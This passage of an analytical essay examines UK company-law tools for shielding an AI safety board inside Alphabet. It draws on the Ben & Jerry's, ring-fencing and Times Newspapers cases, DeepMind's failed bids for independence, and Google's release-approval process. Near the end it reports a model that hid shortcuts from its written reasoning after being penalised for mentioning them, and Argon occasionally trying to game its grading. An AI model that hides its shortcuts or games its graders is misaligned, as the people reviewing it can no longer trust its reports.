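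But the Trust couldn't enforce a safety purpose in the articles. A company's articles are a contract between the company and its members. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce many contracts made for their benefit, but it does not apply to articles. A member can ask a court to stop directors from exceeding their powers, but the only member is DeepMind Holdings. It could also delete the article, so a safety purpose would protect honest directors only for as long as DeepMind Holdings chose to keep it.

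### Entrenched articles

Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a company require more than a special resolution to change chosen articles. According to ACCA, the accountancy body, it replaced the practice of putting a clause in the memorandum and declaring it unalterable. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, by the law firm Myerson, gives the example of an article that nobody can change without a third party's consent. DeepMind's articles could likewise require the Trust's consent to changes.

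Entrenching the article would fail in a company with one member. Under section 22(3), reproduced in *A company's constitution* (2017), entrenchment does not prevent a change "by agreement of all the members of the company". DeepMind Holdings is the only member, so it could remove the article without asking the Trust. Entrenchment protects some members against others, so it would matter only if the company had a second member.

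### A special share

DeepMind Technologies could issue one special share to the Trust. The share might carry no dividend and no vote on ordinary business, but the company would need the Trust's consent to change the safety articles, appoint or remove directors, or sell its research. The British government uses its special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems to limit foreign control.

The Trust would then be a member, so DeepMind Holdings alone could no longer give the agreement of all the members. The Act also normally requires the holders of three-quarters of a class of shares to agree before a company changes the rights of that class, and the Trust would hold the whole class.

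Section 168 is a harder problem because it lets members remove a director by ordinary resolution, whatever the articles provide. The House of Lords allowed a way around it in *Bushell v Faith* (1970). Two sisters and their brother each held 100 shares in a family company, and the sisters tried to vote him off the board. The articles tripled the votes of any director facing removal, so he had 300 votes to their 200 and kept his seat. The Trust's share could likewise carry a million votes on any resolution to remove a director.

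DeepMind Technologies would no longer be wholly owned, because it would have a member independent of Alphabet. It would still be a subsidiary, because DeepMind Holdings would keep most of the votes on other matters. The financial cost would probably be small, since UK companies can generally share tax losses within a group if the parent owns at least 75% of the ordinary shares. The company would lose the exemption that lets it leave its dealings with other Alphabet companies out of its accounts, but outsiders would benefit from seeing those dealings.

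The protection the share gives would depend on who chose the Trust's trustees. If Alphabet appointed and could dismiss them, the Trust might be acting on Alphabet's behalf. The company could then still count as wholly owned, and the share would give no protection.

### A company limited by guarantee

The members of a company limited by guarantee each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and the articles determine who can join. If the members were independent scientists, Alphabet could not vote to replace the board. The members could change the articles, and could go to court if the directors ignored them.

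Such a company would normally not be a subsidiary of Alphabet. Alphabet could pay it for research but couldn't sell it or own its profits, so Alphabet would have little reason to put valuable models there. English law also has no direct way for DeepMind Technologies, a company with shares, to become one limited by guarantee. A more realistic plan might be for the Trust itself to be a guarantee company and hold the special share.

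Independence would still depend on the members. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, is a guarantee company that once had dozens of outside members, but the transport secretary became its only member in 2015. Under its articles (Network Rail, 2019), the minister is the "Special Member" and can appoint a "Special Director".

### A contract, and the limits set by *Russell*

*Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation Ltd* (1992) is the leading case on what a company can promise about its own constitution. According to Wikiwand's *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corp Ltd*, four executives each held 20 shares in Tyrone Brick Limited alongside a bank. The shareholders and the company had agreed not to create new share capital unless they all consented in writing. The board later proposed a large increase, and Russell, one of the executives, sued to hold the others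 to the agreement.

The House of Lords held that the company's own promise in the agreement was invalid, because a company cannot sign away a power that Parliament gave it. It upheld the shareholders' promises to one another, because shareholders can agree how to use their votes. The same reasoning applies to the articles. Tax Journal describes a term restricting a company's statutory power to amend them as a "nullity".

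DeepMind Technologies therefore couldn't make a binding promise to the Trust never to change its articles. DeepMind Holdings could promise never to vote for a change, and a court could enforce that promise. But Lord Davey explained in *Welton v Saffery*, an 1897 case that the House of Lords approved in *Russell*, that these contracts create only personal obligations. If DeepMind Holdings transferred its share to another Alphabet company, that company could vote as it liked. The contract should therefore forbid a transfer unless the new owner makes the same promise.

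The Trust could sign the contract itself or, under the 1999 Act, enforce a contract between other parties that gave it a right to do so. Once the Trust had told those parties that it accepted the right, they would normally need its consent to change or cancel that right. But a contract can exclude this protection, so the Trust's lawyers should check the clause on amendments first.

A contract could also bind Google LLC and Alphabet, which the articles of DeepMind Technologies cannot do. Its main weakness is that the Trust would need to get a court order before Google released a dangerous model. Damages after the release would be worth little, because the Trust would have lost no money. To warn the Trust in time, the contract could require 60 days' notice of a release and give the Trust the test results.

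| Tool | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it | Is the company still wholly owned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety purpose in the articles | The parent | The company and the parent | Yes |
| Entrenched articles, one member | The parent | The company and the parent | Yes |
| Special share held by the Trust | The parent and the Trust together | The Trust, as a member | No, but it is still a subsidiary |
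| Guarantee company | Its independent members | Its members | No, and it is usually not a subsidiary |
| Contract with the Trust | The parties, including the Trust | The Trust | Yes |

### Ben & Jerry's

The best-known attempt to protect a subsidiary's board by contract was made at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Unilever (2000) announced it was buying the company for $326 million. Under the merger agreement, Ben & Jerry's became a wholly owned subsidiary but kept a mostly independent board.

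B Lab, which certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards, published the main terms. Seven of the 11 directors were independent and chose their own successors. Unilever's American subsidiary Conopco, the sole shareholder, had to elect those successors and could remove an independent director only if most of the seven asked it to. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission. It could also stop the chief executive from launching a product or approving an advertisement that it reasonably thought would damage the integrity of the brand.

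Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It had the final say on the annual business plan and could hire and fire the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

The agreement was weaker on enforcement. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the deal. But the full text, which co-founder Ben Cohen (2022) gave to a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, limits that right to a few terms, such as job protections and a fund for socially minded businesses. Any director could sue over the rules on appointments and removals, but no individual director or outsider had a right to enforce the terms on the social mission. B Lab had noticed a "lack of clarity" about the board's right to sue years before anyone tested it.

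The arrangement lasted for two decades, and the independent directors used their powers. They say in a court brief, filed jointly with the company's charitable foundation, that they kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients (Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026)).

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee who would keep selling there. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. The two sides settled that December. The ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, and Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority.

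The independent directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking four calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board (Fortune (2024)). They later alleged that a Unilever executive had told the chief executive, Dave Stever, to "limit the board access to management", and that his performance review criticised him for giving in to the board. Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

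In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a separate company, Magnum. Within days Magnum introduced new rules on who could be a director of Ben & Jerry's, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members had gone by late January. The independent directors also allege that Magnum changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without them (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026)). Unilever says the changes lawfully applied governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

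On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors could not sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, because their powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include bringing such a suit (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)). The directors had argued that, without this power, only Unilever or a chief executive it had chosen could sue Unilever for the company.

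The case continues. Castel let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments Unilever had allegedly missed (Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). If they win on eligibility, it will be because the merger agreement protected directors' seats.

Ben & Jerry's had three new independent directors by the end of August (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum had allegedly cut the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's funding and evicted it from its offices, and the foundation planned to suspend its work at the end of the year unless a court helped it (FoodBev Media, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations amid Magnum Ice Cream Company dispute*). In October the founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, 2026,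 *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and says they attacked her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, a parent sometimes has a good reason to remove a director. A director isn't independent if the parent decides whether the reason is good enough, but the other directors may protect a friend if the decision is left to them. An AI safety board would be better off with an outside person to judge these cases.

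The drafters also protected directors from dismissal but did not say whether the parent could change who was eligible to serve. An agreement for DeepMind would need to cover eligibility, quorum and board size as well, since changing any of them can have the same effect as dismissing a director.

### Ring-fenced banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament made the largest UK banks separate ordinary customers' deposits from most of their investment banking. Since January 2019, a separate company, called a ring-fenced bank, has had to hold those deposits. HSBC UK and Barclays Bank UK, for example, are each wholly owned by a group whose investment bankers might want to use the ring-fenced bank's money.

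The law requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, to make rules that let a ring-fenced bank take decisions independently of its group. The chair and at least half of the other directors must be independent. No more than a third of the board can be employees or directors of other companies in the group. The PRA can adjust these rules for a particular bank.

The parent still owns all the shares and can replace directors, but the new board has to meet the same rules, and the PRA must approve the people in the most senior positions. If HSBC removed every independent director of HSBC UK, HSBC UK would immediately be in breach of the rules, and the regulator could act without waiting for anyone to sue.

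The rules also cover money and staff. A ring-fenced bank has its own capital and must deal with the rest of its group on the same terms it would give an outside company. If it gets regular services from within the group, the supplier must be a company on its own side of the ring fence or a dedicated service company. These rules are meant to keep the bank running if the group's investment bank collapses.

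These boards have not had a well-known public dispute with their parents, so it's hard to know how they would act in one. Their protection also depends on the government's continued support. In March 2023 the government gave HSBC special exemptions from the ring-fencing rules so it could rescue Silicon Valley Bank's UK business, and in 2025 it raised the main threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion to £35 billion of deposits. Both changes may have been sensible, but a safety board that relied on a regulator could lose its protection just as quickly in an emergency or a race with another country.

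### Times Newspapers

Rupert Murdoch's News International bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. The trade secretary, John Biffen, could have referred the deal to the competition authorities, but he approved it on conditions meant to protect the editors from their new owner. The company could not appoint or dismiss either editor without the approval of a majority of its independent national directors. These directors also had to approve new members of their own group. Breaking the conditions was a criminal offence.

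Harold Evans lasted a year as editor of *The Times*. Murdoch asked him to resign in March 1982, and he at first refused but then gave in. The independent directors had the power to block a dismissal, but they could not use it because Evans resigned. An owner can make a job unbearable without formally ending it, and could force out the head of an AI safety team in the same way.

The independent directors had more effect in 2013, when the company wanted to move John Witherow from *The Sunday Times* to *The Times* and replace him with Martin Ivens. They worried that this was a step towards merging the papers and withheld their approval. Both men had to work as "acting" editors for most of the year before the directors agreed.

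Ministers ended the protection at the company's request. In 2019 Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, let the two papers share journalists, and in 2022 his successor Nadine Dorries released the company from its undertakings. For both changes, the company argued that the newspaper industry had been transformed since 1981. The independent directors could resist the owner, but they could not keep the undertakings in force without the government.

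A promise that only a minister can enforce is therefore likely to weaken once ministers lose interest. Giving a charity its own right to sue would help, though the charity would need money for lawyers, and its trustees could lose interest too.

### Would such a board work for an AI company?

One objection is that two boards would divide responsibility. If DeepMind's board could veto a release, Alphabet might relax its own checks and assume that DeepMind's board would catch any problem. The boards could also disagree about where each one's authority ended. At Ben & Jerry's, the board was responsible for the social mission and Unilever for operations, but a public statement about Gaza could affect both.

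This is a good argument against giving a board a vague responsibility for "safety", but not against every veto. The board's veto could cover only the release of models above a set capability level, with written reasons and a 30-day limit on each decision. Alphabet would stay responsible for everything else, and would still have to do its own checks on any model the subsidiary's board approved.

Another objection is that nobody will invest billions in a company they can't control. Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's despite its independent board, which is some evidence against this. But that is a small sum by the standards of AI, and delaying an advertisement costs far less than delaying a frontier model. If a new model would earn £200 million a month and the board delayed it for three months, Alphabet would lose £600 million, and perhaps some customers to competitors.

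A parent might accept that risk if delays were rare, or if it thought a disaster would do much more harm. The risk would be easier to accept if competitors faced the same rule. The large banks disliked ring-fencing, but none of them could gain an advantage by refusing it. A company that creates a board voluntarily bears the whole burden itself, so the objection is much stronger against a voluntary board than against a law.

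The most serious objection is that legal power over DeepMind Technologies does not bring control of the technology, because the company neither employs the researchers nor owns the machines they use. A perfectly drafted special share could let the Trust stop Alphabet from replacing Yi and Bohan, but Google could still move the research to another subsidiary, leaving the directors on the board of a company with no work.

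Alphabet could fix this by moving the chips, the staff and the models into DeepMind Technologies. That would resemble ring-fencing and be slow and expensive. Even then, Google could build a second AI team elsewhere in the group.

A cheaper solution would be for Alphabet to promise the Trust by contract that no company Alphabet controlled would release a model above the threshold without the board's approval. The board would need the full test results, a budget paid in advance by Alphabet, and a few technical staff whom Google could not reassign. The Trust would need the right to go to court before a release.

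That contract could give the directors real authority even if DeepMind Technologies owned almost nothing of value. But it would work equally well for a committee with no connection to DeepMind Technologies, because the authority would come from Alphabet's promise and the Trust's right to enforce it.

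## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

DeepMind's founders began asking Google for binding promises about safety before selling it the company, and they were still asking in 2021. The contracts and proposals are private, so outsiders rely mainly on three journalists and their sources. Hal Hodson wrote about DeepMind in 2019 for *1843*, the Economist's magazine. Parmy Olson reported the end of the talks for the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Sebastian Mallaby published *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, in 2026.

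### What Google promised in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders wanted Google's money and computers, but also some control over what Google did with their work. Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy a year later that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

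The founders had the most power just before the sale, when they and the other shareholders could still refuse to sell. Afterwards, Google controlled the shares and had its own people on the statutory board, so a promise of independence would last only if someone outside Google had the right to enforce it.

The ethics board doesn't seem to have had that protection. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on it. In her 2024 book *Supremacy*, Olson reported that the board met in 2015 at Elon Musk's company SpaceX and never met again. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, now one of Google's main competitors. Google therefore had a fair reason not to show outsiders like Musk its most sensitive research, but it could have replaced them with people who had no conflict of interest.

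If the board was only an advisory panel, Google had no duty to keep calling meetings, and the members had no legal right to complain when the meetings stopped.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's source described a much stronger agreement, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. The source said that DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. It was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An Ethics Board, which reportedly included all three founders, would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

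The source thought this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". Futurism, which also covered Hodson's article, concluded that AGI might stay with Hassabis and his team instead of becoming just another Google technology.

That would be an extraordinary power inside a wholly owned subsidiary, but Google owned the other party to the contract after the sale. Two companies can normally cancel a contract between them if both agree. Directors chosen by Google could sign for DeepMind, and Google's managers could sign for Google. DeepMind's directors would have had to consider whether cancelling was good for DeepMind, but Google, as sole shareholder, could have forgiven them if it wasn't good for the company.

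The agreement would have been much harder to cancel if the founders had also signed it as individuals, or if the Ethics Board's members had their own right to enforce it under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. DeepMind's lawyers presumably saw the problem and may have dealt with it in one of these ways.

The agreement's value would also depend on who decided whether a system was AGI. The Ethics Board could take control of a model over Google's objections if the decision was the board's, but if Google had to agree, it could keep saying that each new model fell slightly short. Nobody had to settle this in 2014, when AGI seemed decades away to most people. But in August 2026 Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", in the message that Google published, so this could matter soon if the agreement is still in force.

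A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so the agreement would not automatically have covered Alphabet, which became Google's parent in 2015. 9to5Google assumed that it did. Google would still have had to keep its own promises, but unless Alphabet also signed, the Ethics Board might have had no claim against Alphabet or its other subsidiaries.

Neither company is known to have published the agreement, relied on it or announced its end. The founders spent years afterwards asking for a new structure, which suggests that the agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed. A new structure would have been less urgent if they already had secure control of their most important technology. But they may also have wanted a say over systems well short of AGI, which the agreement apparently did not cover.

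### Project Mario

When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, some of its more unusual businesses became separate companies with their own chief executives. DeepMind's leaders hoped for a similar arrangement with stronger guarantees. Mallaby describes a plan called Project Mario, which would have given DeepMind a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

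A majority on a board of nine is five votes, so if DeepMind's members wanted to delay a model and Alphabet's members wanted to release it, each side would have needed two of the independents. Acting alone, Alphabet could no longer have forced a decision through, and DeepMind could not have blocked one. Much would have depended on who chose the independents and their successors.

DeepMind's independence would also have depended on who held its shares. If Alphabet had remained the sole shareholder, it could have appointed more directors at any time, unless it had given someone outside the group the right to block this. Even the merger agreement at Ben & Jerry's did not stop the company's owner from forcing out independent directors.

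Mallaby also reports a $1 billion plan to leave Google. The founders couldn't have taken the company with them, because they had sold it. They would have had to resign, persuade researchers to follow them, and start again without DeepMind's name, code or patents. Their employment contracts might have restricted them too, although English courts enforce a ban on competing only if it is reasonable.

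The $1 billion would have covered just over a year of DeepMind's costs at their 2019 level. DeepMind had revenue of £265.5 million and a loss of £476.6 million that year, according to Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, so its costs were roughly £740 million, and $1 billion was then worth about £780 million. A new lab could have started smaller and looked for more investors, as OpenAI did.

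The threat to leave was probably still the founders' best bargaining tool. They had no votes in DeepMind, but Google had bought the company largely for its people, and no contract could make them stay forever.

Pichai rejected the proposal. He had become Google's chief executive in 2015 and was rebuilding its products around AI. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), he called AI the key to Google's future, and Alphabet had invested billions of dollars in it. Under the Mario plan, Google would have kept paying for research it might not have been allowed to use. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had championed the purchase of DeepMind, ran Alphabet until December 2019, when Pichai also became Alphabet's chief executive.

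### The end of the talks in 2021

DeepMind's leaders also proposed a legal structure like the ones nonprofits use. According to Fudzilla, they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Olson reported that the founders hired an outside lawyer to help and that staff drafted rules to keep DeepMind's AI out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. DeepMind's legal team was preparing for the new structure before the pandemic began in early 2020.

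Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to Olson's May 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Her sources said the new structure made no financial sense for Alphabet after what it had already spent on DeepMind. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council.

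DeepMind responded that it still had operational autonomy. That may well have been true, since Hassabis still ran the lab and chose much of its research. But this autonomy depended on the parent company's permission, and the founders had been asking for independence that the parent couldn't withdraw.

A nonprofit whose members were independent of Alphabet could have given them that, but as far as outsiders know, Google never signed a binding agreement to create one. English law gives very little protection to people whose negotiations fail. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that even an express agreement to negotiate in good faith is unenforceable, because each side must be free to pursue its own interests and walk away. Google could therefore negotiate for years and then stop without owing DeepMind's founders anything.

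### DeepMind Labs Limited

A company called DeepMind Labs Limited appeared on the public register during these talks. It was limited by guarantee, so it had no shares.

Companies House lists Kenneth Yi and Paul Manicle as the first directors of DeepMind Labs. It shows that they became directors of both DeepMind Labs and DeepMind Holdings Limited on 30 August 2019, and the two companies' registration numbers are only 205 apart. DeepMind Holdings became the parent of DeepMind Technologies, but the purpose of DeepMind Labs is much less clear.

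The dates of its filings come from Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a copy of the public record:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2019 | DeepMind Labs begins, with Alphabet as its registered controller |
| 4 November 2019 | DeepMind Holdings replaces Alphabet as registered controller of DeepMind Technologies |
| 6 November 2019 | DeepMind Holdings replaces Alphabet as registered controller of DeepMind Labs |
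| April 2021 | Google ends the independence talks |
| 12 July 2021 | Valentine Bohan replaces Yi and Manicle as the only director of DeepMind Labs |
| April 2023 | Google combines DeepMind with its Brain team |
| June 2023 | DeepMind Labs goes into voluntary liquidation while solvent |
| 10 March 2025 | DeepMind Labs ceases to exist |

No known public evidence links DeepMind Labs to the independence plan. It may have been the planned nonprofit, because it had a suitable legal form, it appeared while DeepMind's lawyers were reportedly preparing for independence, and its owners began closing it two months after DeepMind's merger with Brain.

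There are more ordinary explanations for DeepMind Labs. In 2019 Alphabet created DeepMind Holdings, moved DeepMind Technologies under it, and had its Irish unit waive a £1.1 billion loan. DeepMind Labs could have been part of the same reorganisation, or meant for a research project that never started. Large groups often create companies they hardly use and close them years later.

Even if lawyers did create DeepMind Labs for the independence plan, it never became independent. The register shows that an Alphabet company controlled it throughout. DeepMind Labs' directors were a Google attorney, a regional controller and later Bohan, none of whom was a DeepMind founder or an independent scientist. To make the company independent, Alphabet would have had to admit outside members and give up its own control, and there is no sign that it did either.

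### The limits on military use

The limits on military use lasted longer than the ethics board, partly because Google made a similar promise. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles. It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles in a blog post that day. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).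 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals.

The 2018 pledge was a policy on a website, so Google could change it without anyone's consent. The promise to DeepMind's founders might have been stronger if it was in a contract with them personally. They could then have asked a court to decide whether Gemini contained the technology the promise covered. Google could have replied that Gemini also came from the Brain team, which the founders had never owned. None of the founders is known to have brought such a case.

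Google's employees had no contract to enforce, so they tried other kinds of pressure. Nolan reports that more than 580 of them, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, publicly called the deal's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

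In May a group of staff in London began trying to unionise, partly to regain some influence over these decisions. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily, but offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service, and said it would continue to negotiate in good faith.

A union can sometimes force a British employer to recognise it, but the usual legal procedure covers only bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Winning recognition this way would therefore not give the staff a right to negotiate about weapons. They would also be bargaining with their employers, which don't include DeepMind Technologies according to its 2023 accounts, so Yi and Bohan might not be involved. But a well-organised workforce could threaten to strike or leave, and Google has been paying large bonuses to keep some researchers.

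### Google's reasons for keeping control

Google had strong financial reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It had bought the company at a high price, covered its losses for years and supplied the computers it needed. Alphabet's directors would have had to explain to their own shareholders why outsiders should control what that money produced.

The case became stronger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's two leading AI teams, DeepMind and Brain, were competing with each other for people and computing power while a smaller company took the lead. When Pichai combined them in April 2023, Google DeepMind said the change would help it develop more capable AI "safely and responsibly". In late 2025 the combined team's Gemini 3 model outperformed its competitors, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users,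 and Hassabis was calling the unit Google's AI "engine room".

There is also a safety argument for integration. If DeepMind had left, Google would still have had Brain, and would probably have built the same kinds of models without Hassabis and his colleagues. DeepMind would have become another independent lab in the race, in need of a lot of money, and might have followed the same path as OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because its founders didn't trust Google to control AGI. Within four years it had created a profit-making arm to raise money, and it went on to speed up the race that some of its founders had feared.

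Integration created its own pressures, however. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, and Nolan quotes an engineer who had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with competitors. Pichai told staff in August that they had to "continue to move fast". A researcher who wanted another month of safety tests would have had to ask managers who were already behind schedule. An independent board with its own funding might have been more likely to grant that request, although it would have faced competitive pressure too.

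### Hassabis's later view

By the time Mallaby's book came out, Hassabis had lost much of his earlier faith in governance structures. He had come to believe that taking part in the important decisions mattered more.

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 gives this view some support. Its nonprofit board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. They had the legal authority that DeepMind's founders had wanted, but too little support from employees.

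But OpenAI's directors also explained themselves badly, and a board with better reasons and more support from staff might have won. DeepMind's history provides little evidence of how a strong legal arrangement would work in practice, because Google rejected the most ambitious proposals before they took effect. The review agreement might be an exception, but nobody outside the companies knows whether anyone ever tried to use it.

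Influence inside a parent company is also easy to lose. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while before he stopped running the division in August 2026. Some employees wondered whether he would end up leaving the company after becoming chair. Google described the new role as an expanded one, but Pichai doesn't have to take Hassabis's advice.

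Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed the Pentagon deal in April 2026. He had once asked Google to keep the lab's technology from military use, and he was as well placed as anyone at DeepMind to object to the deal. It is not publicly known whether he did.

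## Who decides on safety at Google DeepMind and similar units

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, then its latest frontier model, to the public on 13 October 2026. Someone at Google must have decided that it was safe enough to release. Google has published a good deal about how it tests models, but much less about who makes that decision.

### From safety test to launch

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, contains Google's rules for dangerous models. The rules cover severe risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. For each risk, Google has defined at least one "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

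A release should go roughly like this:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, staff test how close it is to each level.
2. If the model has reached a level, they add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and test whether people can get around them.
3. They assess the remaining risk. For a critical level they also write a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.
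4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google promises not to release the model until this has happened.
5. After the release, staff watch for incidents and send important changes to the safety case back to the governance function.

Google does not identify the "governance function" anywhere in the framework. The best clue is a statement in Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI, published two months earlier, that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The forum is probably the governance function for most releases, but Google's description does not cover who sits on it, who appoints them, or whether one member's objection can stop a launch.

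Several other bodies give advice. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI.

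| Body | What it does | Who appoints its members | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI Safety Council | Recommends safety measures | Not stated | Advisory only |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews projects against the AI principles | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises on long-term risks and benefits | Not stated | Advisory only |
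| Alphabet's board | Supervises Alphabet's management | Shareholders | Shareholders, by replacing directors |

In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that might approve its response to a model nearing a critical level. Version 3.1 is less specific and names none of them.

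A member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but called the new section on governance thin. In that section, Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but not who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

Managers can normally overrule a committee of their own staff unless someone above them has limited that power. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the division since August 2026, and Sundar Pichai could therefore probably each overrule the Launch Review forum, either to stop a launch it had approved or to allow one it had rejected.

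#### How much room the framework leaves

Whoever makes the decision has a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". It also lets reviewers consider what other companies have released. Suppose a new Gemini model could help someone plan a cyberattack, but a competitor's public model with weaker safeguards could already do the same. Reviewers could conclude that releasing Gemini would add little risk.

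That is reasonable for a single release, since holding Gemini back would not remove the competitor's model. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

The framework also restricts release much more than training or transfer. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google needs adequate security before developing it further, but needs safeguards against misuse only before releasing it externally, which it defines as releasing it to "entities outside of Google". A transfer from DeepMind Technologies to Google LLC would presumably be internal, and would need approval under the framework only if Google planned a high-risk use, such as automating AI research.

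### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it would be available soon (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The model went first to people who defend computer systems against attack (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu announced its general release 13 days later.

Defenders should get early access to a model that can find security flaws, because they can fix some of the flaws before attackers get the same tool. The framework allows a small release to trusted testers before the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. Google may not have needed that exception for Argon, since it could have finished the assessment before the early release.

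Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &amp; Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers tests by Google and outside organisations. It reports that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". This matters because a model reaches one of the critical levels if it makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

The people who approve a release depend on informative tests, and Google has found one way that tests can mislead them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it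 was behaving better. Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Kavukcuoglu announced the release and also runs the division whose forum approves releases. The forum may be willing to refuse approval, but its members probably work for managers who want the model released. Directors of a subsidiary are often in the same position.

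### Whether the statutory board has a part

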